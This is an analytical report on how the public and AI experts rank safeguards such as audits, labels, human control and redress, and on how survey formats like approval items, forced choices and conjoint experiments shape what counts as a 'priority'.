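# Which AI Safeguards the Public Prioritizes, Which Experts Prioritize, and How to Weigh the Two

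## The safeguards being ranked and the people who rank them

An AI safeguard is any measure meant to prevent or reduce harm from artificial intelligence, such as a label on a synthetic photograph, a safety test before a company releases a model, or a law that forbids some use. Companies and governments cannot do everything at once, so researchers ask people which safeguards matter most, and the answers depend a good deal on whom they ask. In *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025) asked 40 US residents how to prevent harms from AI-written media. The participants most often called for fact checking, education in digital literacy, and transparency rules such as labels. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 experts to assess 27 measures for reducing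 systemic risks, which are harms on the scale of a whole society. These experts favored reports of safety incidents, outside audits of models, and risk assessments before release.

Some of this difference may reflect disagreement between the public and the experts, but the two groups also answered different questions about different harms, and the experts chose from a list someone else wrote.

### Eight families of safeguard

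Research papers usually call a safeguard a "mitigation". In *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025) define the term as "an action that reduces the likelihood or impact of a risk", which includes both measures taken before harm occurs, such as safety tests, and measures that reduce its effects afterwards, such as compensation. They collected 831 such actions from 13 documents by governments, standards bodies and research organizations, mostly in the US, the UK and the European Union, and sorted nearly all of them into 23 subcategories. Several of these, such as board structure and conflict-of-interest rules, concern a company's internal workings and would mean little to most survey respondents. Grouping safeguards more broadly by what they do makes it easier to put public and expert answers under the same headings.

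| Family | What it means | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Human review | A person checks, or can overturn, an AI system's output or decision in a particular case | A loan officer rereads an application that software refused, and may approve it |
| Human control | People keep the ability to direct, restrict or shut down an AI system as a whole | A city can order every driverless taxi off the road during a flood |
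| Training | Someone teaches people to handle AI, or changes how a model behaves | A school teaches pupils to check a chatbot's claims |
| Monitoring | Someone watches a system in use for errors or misuse | A chatbot company scans requests for attempts to write malware |
| Transparency | Outsiders learn that AI is in use, how it works or what has gone wrong | A newspaper labels an article that AI wrote |
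| Third-party audit | A body independent of the developer tests a model or a company's procedures | An outside laboratory tests a hiring program for bias before employers buy it |
| Redress | A harmed person obtains an appeal, a correction or compensation | A tenant whom screening software confused with somebody else gets the record corrected |
| Limits or bans | A law or rule restricts or forbids a use of AI | A university forbids chatbots in examinations |

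Human review and human control are easy to confuse because both put a person in charge of something. With human review, a loan officer can reverse one refusal but cannot withdraw the software. With human control, an executive can withdraw the software but may never see an application. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reported for the polling center AP-NORC that eight in ten US adults want the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control. That figure concerns AI as a whole, so it isn't evidence of how many people want a person to reread their own loan application.

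Some of the safeguards that experts and the public favor most do not fit a single row of the table. Incident reporting counts as transparency, because a company discloses failures and near misses to a government or another outside party. A risk assessment counts as internal testing when the developer does it and as a third-party audit when an independent body does. Several of the experts whom Uuk and colleagues surveyed thought that an assessment's value depends heavily on who carries it out. Fact checking, the public's favorite, is human review if an editor reads each AI draft, and closer to monitoring if a platform automatically checks everything it publishes.

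Specialists have trouble with the vocabulary too. Saeri and colleagues found that people use "red teaming" (attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses) to describe different activities by different actors. They also cite an earlier survey of AI experts in which 26% answered "I don't know" about enterprise risk management, the highest share for any practice. If experts struggle with these terms, a lay respondent who gives a safeguard a low score may simply not know what it is.

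### Two meanings of training

Training needs more care than the other families of safeguards because the word refers to two unrelated activities. One is instructing people, as when a hospital teaches its nurses when to distrust a diagnostic program or a company shows its staff what not to paste into a chatbot. The other is model training, in which a language model learns from large amounts of text and developers then adjust its behavior.

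Uuk and colleagues call this later adjustment "harmlessness training" when it aims to keep a model from unsafe behavior, and they name two techniques for it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of a chatbot's answers and pick the better one. The developer trains a separate scoring model to predict their picks, then adjusts the chatbot so that its answers score higher. Direct preference optimization skips the scoring model and adjusts the chatbot directly from the comparisons.

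Teaching people leaves the system as it is and relies on each user to catch the problem each time. Adjusting the model reaches all of its users at once, including those who would never take a course, but a determined user may still find a way around the change. Schools and employers bear most of the cost of teaching, while the developer bears most of the cost of adjusting the model. A survey item about "better AI training" would therefore be close to useless. A teacher would probably think of a course and an engineer of a change to the model, so both could approve without supporting the same safeguard.

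### Lay stakeholders and experts

A lay stakeholder is a person whom AI affects and who has no professional link to building, studying or regulating it. Barnett and colleagues use nearly the same definition, a member of the public with no formal or professional link to the technology at hand, and argue that such people can describe how a harm plays out where they live and work. Whether someone counts as a lay stakeholder therefore depends on the technology being studied. A nurse is a layperson on language models but a specialist on hospital wards, so a study of medical AI could recruit her as either.

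The people most exposed to harm from AI often cannot prevent it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts give anonymous ratings over several rounds and may revise them after seeing one another's answers. The 272 participants judged two groups the most vulnerable to AI risks: people who use AI, and "affected stakeholders", such as consumers or workers about whom an AI system makes decisions, whether or not they use it. The participants placed the main responsibility for addressing those risks on developers of general-purpose AI and on governments, regulators and standards bodies. If the participants are right, people who answer public surveys are mostly ranking safeguards that others would have to build and pay for.

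An expert is a person whose work concerns AI or a field that AI endangers. That covers an engineer at an AI company, a lawyer who drafts regulation and a virologist who worries about engineered pathogens, and researchers draw the line in different places:

- For the Delphi study, Saeri and colleagues required two years in a relevant role, such as a post at an AI research lab, a government AI agency or a policy think tank, or else three substantive research contributions on AI risk and governance.
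- Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people and asked for less. One year in a machine learning role after graduation, or one accepted paper, was enough for an invitation.
- Uuk and colleagues picked candidates by hand for their publications and standing in five fields, among them AI safety, critical infrastructure and discrimination. A quarter of the 303 people on their list completed the survey, and only 7.9% of those worked in industry.

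These groups disagree, sometimes sharply. Field asked respondents how far they agreed, from 1 to 5, that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". Academics averaged 2.93 and industry professionals 2.71, but AI safety researchers averaged 1.29. There were only about ten safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship program, so the exact size of the gap is unknown. The disagreement still bears directly on human control. People who expect the off switch to work may see little reason to spend money on it, and people who doubt it may consider it either urgent or hopeless.

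Research fields also differ in the safeguards they favor. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compares 3,555 papers from AI ethics, which mostly studies social harms such as discrimination by deployed systems, and AI safety, which mostly studies the failures and dangerous capabilities of models. Ethics papers discuss people who have no recourse against automated decisions, and they propose participation by those affected and more openness from institutions. Safety papers tend to propose technical remedies, such as making models robust or tracing the internal mechanisms that produce their answers. A language model, whose scores the researchers checked on part of the collection, classified 95.4% of the papers as not engaging substantively with the other field. A panel recruited at an ethics conference would therefore probably rank redress higher than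 one recruited from safety laboratories, and either result could be reported as expert opinion.

### Support, priority and effectiveness

Support is whether a person wants a safeguard at all. Priority is how high they rank it against others when not everything can be done. Effectiveness is whether it would reduce the harm. For example, if a city council is considering a ban on facial recognition, one resident might think the ban would work but oppose it because she wants the police to have the tool. Another might support the ban but want the council to deal with hiring software first.

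The safeguard that the most people support can even differ from the one that most would put first. Suppose that 90 out of 100 people approve of labels on AI content and 60 approve of audits. If everyone had to choose one, and all 60 who approve of audits cared more about audits than about labels, audits would win by 60 to 40 without anyone changing their mind.

Real polls show a milder version of this. In Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 66% of Americans wanted more regulation of AI and only 12% wanted less, but AI came behind inflation and the economy as a task for the president and Congress. A poll can also use the word "prioritize" without asking people to rank anything. In the poll that Labow reported, about eight in ten adults wanted the government to prioritize human control of AI, and about eight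 in ten wanted it to prioritize protecting US workers. Roughly six in ten or more must have said yes to both, and the percentages don't show which they would put first. Barnett and colleagues asked about agreement and priority separately, which showed that proposals for local communities ended up near the bottom mainly because people gave them low priority, with little outright disagreement.

Expert surveys more often ask about effectiveness. Uuk and colleagues told respondents to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator supervised it. An expert could therefore rate a measure highly and still expect it to fail in practice, or think it too expensive. Uuk and colleagues warn against reading the ratings as support for adoption.

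Other expert evidence is even less like a ranking of safeguards. The Delphi panel ranked dangers, and Saeri and colleagues did not ask which safeguards would work against them. A grave danger can be nearly impossible to reduce. How often experts mention a safeguard is also a poor measure of its priority. User rights and recourse, the closest match to redress, accounts for 19 of the 831 measures in the catalog, or 2%. That small share is weak evidence that experts give redress low priority, because the underlying documents mostly address organizations that develop or deploy the most capable general-purpose systems, and Saeri and colleagues caution that frequency need not reflect importance.

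### Comparing answers from separate studies

Researchers rarely survey the public and AI experts together. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* is an exception. It pairs an August 2024 survey of 5,410 US adults with a survey of US-based AI experts and 30 interviews. The public sample is representative of US adults, but the expert results represent only the experts who responded, because Pew lacked comparable knowledge of the whole expert population and left those results unweighted.

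Otherwise, the comparison has to rely on studies that weren't designed to be compared. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) found that public surveys on AI largely lack consistent measures and that results depend heavily on wording, sampling and timing. Most of the studies in the database they used concern US adults. Of the 112 studies whose sampling they examined, 43% recruited people online without any quota or adjustment to match the population.

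The lay media study and the expert survey of 27 measures differ in almost every way that could matter. The lay participants read short stories about news media five years from now, then could write in any action by anyone, including schools and governments. The experts had in mind attacks on infrastructure, damage to elections, weapons and discrimination, and they judged only what AI developers might do. Their list had no item for digital literacy, fact checking or labels, so an expert who thought these vital could say so only in a comment. Few people who have just read a story about sensational news would think of incident reports. Until someone gives both groups the same harm, list and question, the fairest comparison is limited to safeguards that both had a chance to rate, because a safeguard missing from one side's list has no rank there.

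## How to ask people what they prioritize

Even if researchers gave the public and the experts the same list of safeguards, the results would depend on the format of the question. A question reveals a priority only if people must give something up to answer it. The table lists the common formats by how much they make people give up, from least to most.

| Format | What the respondent sees | What number comes out |
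|---|---|---|
| Approval item | One proposal, such as outside audits of AI models, to accept or reject | The share who accept it |
| Rating scale | One proposal and a scale, often from 1 to 7 | An average score |
| Forced choice | Two proposals, such as audits and labels, of which they pick one | The share who pick each |
| Pairwise voting | Many such pairs from a longer list | How often each proposal wins |
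| Conjoint experiment | Two packages whose features vary at random | How much each feature changes a package's chance of winning |

A survey by the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a US nonprofit that advocates AI regulation, is a useful example because it used several of these formats and AIPI published every question. On June 10 and 11, 2026, AIPI polled 1,007 likely voters from opt-in web panels, whose members sign up to answer surveys. It weighted the answers to match the electorate and reported a margin of error of 4.2 percentage points. AIPI wrote the questionnaire itself and is open about its stance. Its release on an earlier poll, *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* (2026), includes a statement that voters "want lawmakers to act."

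### Approval items and rating scales

The best-known figure from the June survey in AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) is that 86% of voters want a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems. Respondents read one sentence proposing such a switch and chose between "agree", "disagree" and "not sure". Only 6% disagreed. The sentence mentioned no drawbacks, such as a delayed release or a hospital losing its software mid-shift, so respondents didn't have to weigh any against the switch.

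It also did not define "off switch". The AI Policy Institute acknowledges this and lists several mechanisms that experts discuss, such as controlling the chips a system needs, revoking access to a model, and cutting the power to a data center. The item therefore has the same problem as one about "better AI training".

Two more statements about control drew nearly the same response. 84% agreed that losing control of AI is a serious risk and that Congress should ensure someone addresses it, and 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it. The gaps between the three are too small to establish an order, and even larger gaps wouldn't establish one because, as in the AP-NORC poll, people could say yes to everything. The statement about Congress also combines a claim about risk with a demand for action, so a voter who doubts the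 risk but would like Congress to look into it has no good answer.

Approval items also suffer from acquiescence bias, the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. Cruz, Bouyamourn and Ornstein (2026), in *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias*, measured it by randomly showing people either a claim or its opposite, such as that Pope Francis endorsed Donald Trump or that he did not. If people responded only to the content, the share accepting the claim would equal the share rejecting its opposite. Among 2,193 people on Cint, the company that supplied AIPI's panels, the share accepting the claim was about 12 points higher. On a better panel, the gap was about 5 points. Cruz and colleagues concluded that attention checks, which were AIPI's main defense against careless answers, can't fully repair a poor sample.

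The 12-point gap comes from factual claims about election campaigns, many of them obscure, so it doesn't transfer directly to the 86%, but it gives a sense of scale. If the pull toward agreement is equally strong for a claim and its opposite, the usual wording overstates agreement by half the gap, or about six points, which would leave support for an off switch near 80%. Acquiescence therefore doesn't threaten the finding that most voters like the idea. The bigger problem for anyone who wants to read the figure as a priority is that the question doesn't mention a trade-off.

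Eight other questions in the survey included one argument for a measure and one against before asking whether people supported it. In AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), support ranged from 55% for shared international standards to 71% for a bill requiring companies to test their most powerful systems before release. All eight measures got less support than any of the three statements about control. The arguments against may have lowered support, but the measures also differed from the statements, so the survey can't show how much of the drop came from the arguments. The details of a measure mattered too, as only 59% supported testing when government experts would do it and critics warned of government influence over private companies.

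A rating scale lets respondents show how strongly they support each proposal. If someone gives audits a 6 and labels a 4, we learn something about how they rank the two. But a respondent can also give everything a 7, and when most answers are near the top, the scale can no longer separate the proposals. Survey researchers call this a ceiling effect. A milder form appeared in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026), which had people in seven countries both choose between regulatory proposals and rate them. Even the less popular options scored above the midpoint, although the choices showed a 12-point gap between safety and innovation.

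The labels on a rating scale also affect how people answer. *Tipping scales*, from the University of Nebraska–Lincoln, describes research in which people rated statements such as "I consider myself a leader" on either an agree/disagree scale or one worded as self-description. The self-description scale produced more varied answers, fewer runs of the same answer, and lower averages on half of the positively phrased statements. The statements were about personality, so the effect may be larger or smaller for safeguards. Still, a scale running from "do this last" to "do this first" would probably reveal more about priority than one running from "disagree" to "agree". Labels need the same care in expert surveys that use ratings, including Delphi studies.

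### Forced choices

Limiting the number of answers can greatly change what people appear to prioritize. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters that ended on June 3, 2026, 27% thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). The title's "don't care" goes too far, since voters can also care about issues outside their top two. The poll ranks political issues, not safeguards, but it shows that people can worry about a risk without making it a priority.

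A forced choice applies the same pressure to two proposals, but the result depends on both of them, and people often quote it as if it measured support for the winner alone. In its questions about local data centers, for example, AIPI paired an identically worded ban with two different alternatives. When the alternative was a data center with no AI-specific rules, 57% of voters chose to ban new data centers from their community and 21% chose to allow them. When the alternative was a data center whose AI systems would be subject to guardrails, 38% chose the ban and 47% chose the data center.

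Support for a ban can fall by 19 points between the two pairings without anyone changing their mind. A voter who likes regulated data centers best, a ban second and unregulated data centers least would choose the ban over unregulated data centers but not over regulated ones. Each figure measures support for the ban against a different alternative, so neither is the "real" level of support. A council member should look at the pairing that most resembles the council's upcoming vote.

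AI Policy Institute's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026) mistakenly reports that 72% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans "would accept" a local data center with guardrails. Those figures come from a choice between a data center with guardrails and one without them. Both options allowed the data center, so people who opposed all data centers could only pick the less bad one or answer "not sure". When the choice was between a ban and a data center with guardrails, Democrats split 44% to 44%, and 54% of Republicans chose the data center.

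The guardrails option was also a bundle. It could include safety requirements, security standards, transparency rules, protections against extreme risks, and help for displaced workers. Voters who wanted only the retraining money would have chosen the same option as voters who wanted only the security standards. The result shows that people preferred the bundle to the ban, but not which parts of the bundle they would keep.

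The survey comes closest to a ranking in three head-to-head comparisons of broad approaches to advanced AI. Voters preferred regulatory guardrails to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and guardrails to a temporary ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%. They preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%. Together, these results put guardrails first, the ban second, and no regulation last. But the approaches are so broad that a company that has already accepted guardrails would learn little about which ones to build first.

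AIPI also compared eight ways of asking about federal oversight, five of them forced choices and three of them questions about a single proposal. Support ranged from 59% to 78% and was highest when the alternative was no regulation. AIPI describes its forced choices as setting each option against its strongest objection, but in this one it listed no drawback of guardrails, while mentioning that they would help prevent bioweapons. Required review beat voluntary review by a smaller margin, 65% to 22%. AIPI acknowledges in the web version of the report that "the size of the oversight majority depends on the question."

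All eight questions offered a choice between more oversight and less. A majority chose more under every wording, which is good evidence that most voters on this panel want oversight, but the answers give no evidence about which kind they want most. Even the one question that used the word "prioritize" is little help, because it offered just two goals, keeping powerful AI from America's enemies or giving developers freedom to innovate, and 71% chose the first. A voter whose main concern was unfair hiring software had to choose between two goals that had little to do with it.

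### Pairwise voting and how firm the choices are

In pairwise voting, each respondent makes a series of forced choices between two items from a longer list, and the researchers count how often each item wins. Eight safeguards make 28 pairs, and different people can answer different pairs, so nobody has to rank the whole list. The resulting ranking is relative to that list, though. If the organizers add several unpopular proposals, the other items win more often without becoming more popular.

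A bigger worry is that people may not hold firm views about trade-offs they have never considered. To test this, Mitic, Sedahmed and colleagues (2026), in *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance*, recruited 1,789 US adults through Prolific, an online research platform, and showed them ten short dilemmas about how a chatbot should behave. Each dilemma set two of five values (safety, helpfulness, honesty, autonomy and equity) against each other. In one, a user with little savings wants help with a resignation letter after a bad day, and the chatbot can either write it at once or first go through the user's finances. After the tenth dilemma, participants saw all ten again with the two options in reverse order.

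On average, the 1,649 people whose answers the researchers kept made the same choice both times in 79.3% of dilemmas. They changed about one choice in five within minutes. Random choices would match 50% of the time, so the answers carry real information, but they are well short of settled.

*Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments* (Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues, 2026) models unreliable answers as swaps, in which a person gives the opposite of the answer they prefer with some probability *e*. Two answers to the same question match if neither is swapped or if both are, so the matching rate is (1 − *e*)² + *e*². If *e* is the same for every person and question, a matching rate of 0.793 implies that *e* is about 0.12, or one answer in eight. A true split of 70 to 30 would then appear as roughly 65 to 35. Random swaps pull results toward an even split, which makes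 a strong priority look weaker but can't turn a minority into a majority. A habit of picking the first option is a bigger problem, because it can create a majority if everybody sees the options in the same order.

The model assumes that everyone has a real preference, but some people may not have one. Mitic and colleagues interpret the flips as near-indifference, and their timing data support that. People took an average of nine seconds longer on the dilemmas they later answered inconsistently, whereas careless people would presumably have been faster. The flip rate also varied by topic. It was 11.5% for the resignation letter and 26.7% for a dilemma about whether to include weak, contested studies in a student's paper on racial achievement gaps.

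*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) found a similar pattern over a longer period. Participants chose which of two patients should receive a kidney, answering some of the same pairs in up to ten sessions over two weeks. They departed from their own usual answer about 10–18% of the time on pairs that divided the group, and almost never on pairs where nearly everyone agreed. The two studies were small, with 30 and 82 participants, but the result is plausible. Asking once is enough when one option matters far more to a person, but a single answer poorly predicts what they will choose next week when the options are close.

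The 0.793 rate may overstate how consistent people are. The researchers told participants that the dilemmas would be repeated to measure consistency, so some may have tried to remember their first answers. The researchers also excluded anyone who was never consistent. The study compared values in chatbot behavior, so the rate could be higher or lower for choices between safeguards such as audits and appeals.

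Repeatable choices don't always form a single ranking, either. Among the 504 people who were consistent on all ten dilemmas, only 22.6% made choices that fitted a single order of the five values. Random answers would have done so 11.7% of the time. The other people's choices contained a cycle, such as safety over honesty, honesty over autonomy, and autonomy over safety. This needn't be irrational, because each pair of values came with its own story. A person can reasonably put safety first when a user wants to build a drone and autonomy first when a user wants to write a satirical sketch. People may rank safeguards in the same way, with appeals first for loan decisions and audits first for models that could help to make weapons. If so, a single list of the public's priorities would leave out how they change with the situation.

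Inconsistent answers from individuals matter less when measuring a group's priorities, because averaging over many people makes the result more stable. A 40-point lead can hold even if many people change their answers. A narrow lead is much weaker evidence. For example, helpfulness beat equity by 52.2% to 47.8% among people who answered that dilemma consistently, but 17.8% of participants switched their answers.

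### Conjoint experiments

In a conjoint experiment, respondents choose between two packages of features that vary at random, and usually repeat this with several more pairs. The random variation lets researchers work out what each feature contributed to the choices. Many other forced-choice questions don't allow this because they bundle features together.

The usual estimate is the average marginal component effect (AMCE), which is the average change in the chance that people choose a package when one feature changes and the others vary at random. According to *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026), Hainmueller and colleagues introduced the measure in 2014.

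Here is an invented example. A town plans to buy a chatbot that advises residents on welfare benefits, and researchers show residents pairs of packages. In each package, an outside body either audits the chatbot or doesn't, and the yearly cost per household is either $5 or $50. All four combinations appear equally often. These invented figures show how often residents chose each one:

| | $5 per household | $50 per household |
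|---|---|---|
| With an audit | 80% | 40% |
| Without an audit | 50% | 30% |

The audit raises a package's chance of being chosen by 30 points when the package costs $5 and by 10 points when it costs $50, so the audit's AMCE is the average, 20 points. Raising the cost from $5 to $50 lowers the chance by 40 points with an audit and by 20 without one, so the AMCE of the higher cost is −30 points. On average, then, the audit wasn't worth an extra $45 to these residents, which we couldn't have learned from an approval item.

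Researchers sometimes report marginal means instead. A marginal mean is how often people chose packages with a given feature, here 60% with an audit and 40% without. The AMCE is the difference between the two.

Suppose the packages also varied whether a refused applicant could appeal to a person, and this feature had an AMCE of 15 points at either price. Audits, at 20, would outrank appeals. But if nine in ten packages had cost $50, and the audit's effect at each price had stayed the same, its AMCE would have been (0.1 × 30) + (0.9 × 10) = 12 points, and appeals would have ranked first even though the residents' preferences were the same. A conjoint ranking is therefore only as realistic as the packages in the experiment. The size of each step matters too, since a cost that rose to $500 would probably have had a much larger effect than either safeguard.

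An AMCE can also differ from what most people want, because it combines how many people favor a feature with how strongly it affects their choices. In another invented town, the packages again vary only in audit and cost. Sixty of 100 residents always choose the cheaper package or, if the costs are equal, the one without an audit. The other 40 always choose the audited package if only one has an audit, and otherwise choose at random. An audit lowers a package's chance of being chosen by 25 points among the 60 and raises it by 50 points among the 40. The AMCE is the average, (0.6 × −25) + (0.4 × 50) = 5 points in favor of audits, although 60% of residents would vote against an audit at equal cost.

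Conjoint tasks are also tiring, which makes people's answers less reliable. Clayton and colleagues repeated eight published conjoint studies and found that people who saw the same task twice, moments apart, chose the same package only about 75% of the time. By the formula above, about one answer in seven was swapped. Correcting for this error often makes the published estimates stronger, though some become weaker and a few change sign. Researchers can estimate the error by repeating one task for each respondent, so a conjoint study that reports no such check deserves some suspicion.

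### Is a published "priority" really one?

- **Did people have to give something up?** If they could say yes to everything, the figure measures support. The 86% for an off switch fails here.
- **What was the alternative?** A percentage from a forced choice needs its rival beside it, and that rival should be something a government or company might actually do.
- **Did the question name a cost?** Check whether every option came with a drawback or only the one that lost.
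- **Did one safeguard win, or a bundle?** A package of five measures can win when people care about only one of them.
- **What was missing from the list?** People can't prioritize a safeguard that nobody offered them.
- **Would the lead survive a second asking?** Look for options in random order, repeated questions and more than one wording, and distrust a lead of a few points.
- **Who asked, and who answered?** An advocacy group can run a sound poll, but read its questions before its headline, and check how it recruited its respondents.

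## What national and cross-country surveys show

National polls mostly measure whether people support a safeguard, not how highly they prioritize it, but the best polls have better samples than opt-in panels. AP-NORC, for example, recruits its panel members at random. A few pollsters have also mentioned a drawback or made respondents choose between options.

### Human control and workers before innovation

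From September 24 to 28, 2026, AP-NORC asked 2,140 US adults how important various goals should be in the government's approach to AI. The margin of error was 2.9 percentage points. Labow reported that eight in ten adults wanted priority for human control, a figure that counts those who rated it "extremely" or "very" important. According to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), about as many gave protecting workers one of those ratings. Most rated limiting environmental harm and growing the economy that highly, about half did so for promoting innovation, and slightly fewer did for competing with China.

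Respondents didn't have to choose between these goals, but their ratings still show some priorities. If 80% gave human control one of the top two ratings and 50% gave innovation one, at least 30% must have rated control above innovation. Human control and protecting workers are goals rather than safeguards, and a government could pursue each in different ways. It could pursue human control through shutdown rules or licensing, and protect workers by paying for retraining or restricting layoffs.

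In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of US adults released on September 30, 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed it. That matches the support for an off switch in the AI Policy Institute's survey, although only the Quinnipiac question included a drawback.

But slower development is a drawback only to people who want AI to develop quickly, and few do. In the AP-NORC poll, 64% of adults said that AI was developing too fast and only 8% that it was developing too slowly. Many of Quinnipiac's respondents may have seen slower development as a second benefit. A delay to medical research would be a harder test, since people look forward to progress there. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* found that 57% expected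 AI to have a positive effect on medical research, compared with 19% for the economy.

Quinnipiac also asked people which of four options for the pace of AI development came closest to their view. Stopping development of powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety was the choice of 30%, while 47% wanted companies to slow down. About 77% therefore wanted development to slow or stop, and the rest chose one of the other two options or had no opinion. Some who chose "slow down" might also accept a halt, so support for one could be higher than 30%.

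In the Annenberg survey of 1,330 US adult citizens, conducted between February 17 and March 20, 2026, 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, 26% said about the right amount, and 8% said too much. Pessimists about AI were the most likely to say "too little", but so did 43% of people who expected AI's impact on the country to be very positive. That group contained only about 90 people, so the figure is rough. These answers don't show what more people wanted the government to do.

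### Safety against innovation in seven countries

Lundgren and Tallberg made people choose. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US, with at least 2,000 people in each country. The respondents came from online panels, with quotas for age, gender and education. Each saw nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI: three pairs about the workplace, three about policing and three about warfare. A short introduction to each topic described both benefits and risks. The proposals varied in three features:

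- **Purpose:** to strengthen people's safety against AI harms, or to strengthen technological innovation in AI.
- **Rule-maker:** government authorities, or technology firms regulating themselves.
- **Level:** national or international.

The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to the chance that people would pick a proposal. An asterisk marks effects that were not statistically significant at the 5% level.

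| Country | Safety instead of innovation | Government instead of firms | International instead of national |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 22.2 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| Germany | 21.0 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| US | 16.8 | 2.8 | 0.4* |
| South Africa | 14.2 | −3.0* | 7.0 |
| Brazil | 9.3 | −2.6 | 4.6 |
| India | 3.0* | 1.6* | 5.4 |
| China | 1.3* | 10.5 | −4.0 |
| All seven | 12.5 | 2.9 | 2.9 |

The overall safety effect of 12.5 points understates the preference for safety over innovation, because in about 43% of pairs both proposals had the same purpose, so purpose couldn't affect the choice. The whole effect comes from the other 57%, where safety must have led innovation by 12.5 ÷ 0.57, or about 22 points, a split of roughly 61 to 39. The same calculation gives about 70 to 30 in the UK and 51 to 49 in China.

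The preference for government over firms is much weaker, at about 52.5 to 47.5, and it depended on when people answered. Lundgren and Tallberg presented the three topics in random order. The government's advantage was 4.0 points larger for the second topic than for the first, and 2.9 points larger for the third. If the average across the three is 2.9, the advantage for the first topic must have been only about half a point. People who had just started the task barely cared who made the rules, so policymakers shouldn't rely much on this result outside the countries where the preference is large.

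China differs most from the overall pattern. Chinese respondents strongly preferred government rules, preferred national to international ones, and showed no clear preference between safety and innovation. Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation by firms. Americans had no preference between national and international rules. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in China and India put more weight on growth, and that people turn to private rules where the state is less able to govern complex technology. Both explanations are plausible, but seven countries are too few to test them.

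Preferences varied less by topic than by country. People favored safety by a similar margin for warfare, the workplace, and policing. International rules added 5.0 points for warfare, compared with 2.2 for the workplace and 1.6 for policing. For the workplace, people had no clear preference between government and firms.

Inattention probably doesn't explain these results. Although about 39% of respondents failed a demanding attention check, those who passed had slightly stronger preferences. But Lundgren and Tallberg didn't repeat any task, so nobody knows how reliable the individual answers were.

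Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that regulation in major powers is out of line with what citizens want. They estimate that people would choose the most popular combination of features, safety with international rules made by governments, about 59% of the time. They would choose the least popular, innovation with national self-regulation, about 41% of the time. The first resembles the EU's AI Act, and the second resembles current US policy. But safety alone accounts for about two-thirds of the 18-point gap, so the evidence that people want a different goal is much stronger than the evidence that they want different institutions. The results also don't show which safeguards people prefer, since audits, bans and appeals could all serve "people's safety".

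### Workplace rules depend on what happens to jobs

A survey of 24,493 people in 11 countries gives a better idea of what people might mean by protecting workers. *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (Sacchi and Buzzelli, 2026) reports the results for Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Norway, Poland, South Korea, Sweden, the UK and the US. The paper dates the fieldwork to spring 2024 in one place and to 2024–2025 in another. Either way, people answered before the arguments of autumn 2026 about slowing down AI.

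In every country, a majority wanted an independent authority to monitor and regulate generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content. Support ranged from about 60% in Italy and South Korea to more than 80% in the UK. Respondents also said how strictly governments should regulate AI at work under different scenarios for jobs and profits. Demand for strict rules was highest when workers lost their jobs and firms made no extra profit, and it fell sharply when AI also created new jobs.

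People seem to have weighed losses against gains, objecting most when nobody gained rather than when firms profited from layoffs. If so, the priority they give to workplace rules depends partly on how they expect AI to affect jobs. Someone who expects AI to create as many jobs as it destroys would want looser rules than a neighbor with the same values who expects mass layoffs. Pollsters who ask only whether to "protect workers" can't distinguish between these two people.

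People also distinguish between ways of helping workers. *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2023 study by Busemeyer and Tober of 24 countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. People who worried more about automation were more supportive of compensation, but not more supportive of spending on education and retraining. A government that responded to worries about AI with training courses might offer something worried workers don't especially want.

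### Distrust of companies without trust in government

Few Americans trust the people who run AI companies. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 45% had no trust at all in these leaders, 29% had "not so much", 21% had some and 3% had a lot. By contrast, people in the seven-country survey generally had more confidence in technology companies than in their own government, especially in India and South Africa. But that question covered technology companies generally, which people may like better than AI companies or their leaders.

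Americans who distrust technology companies don't necessarily want the government to regulate them. Dreksler and colleagues cite a July 2023 poll in which 82% of US voters agreed that technology executives can't be trusted to regulate their own industry. In another 2023 poll, 63% of the US public said that government regulators don't understand new technologies well enough to regulate them. In 2026, AP-NORC found that 39% of adults trusted neither major party to do a good job on AI.

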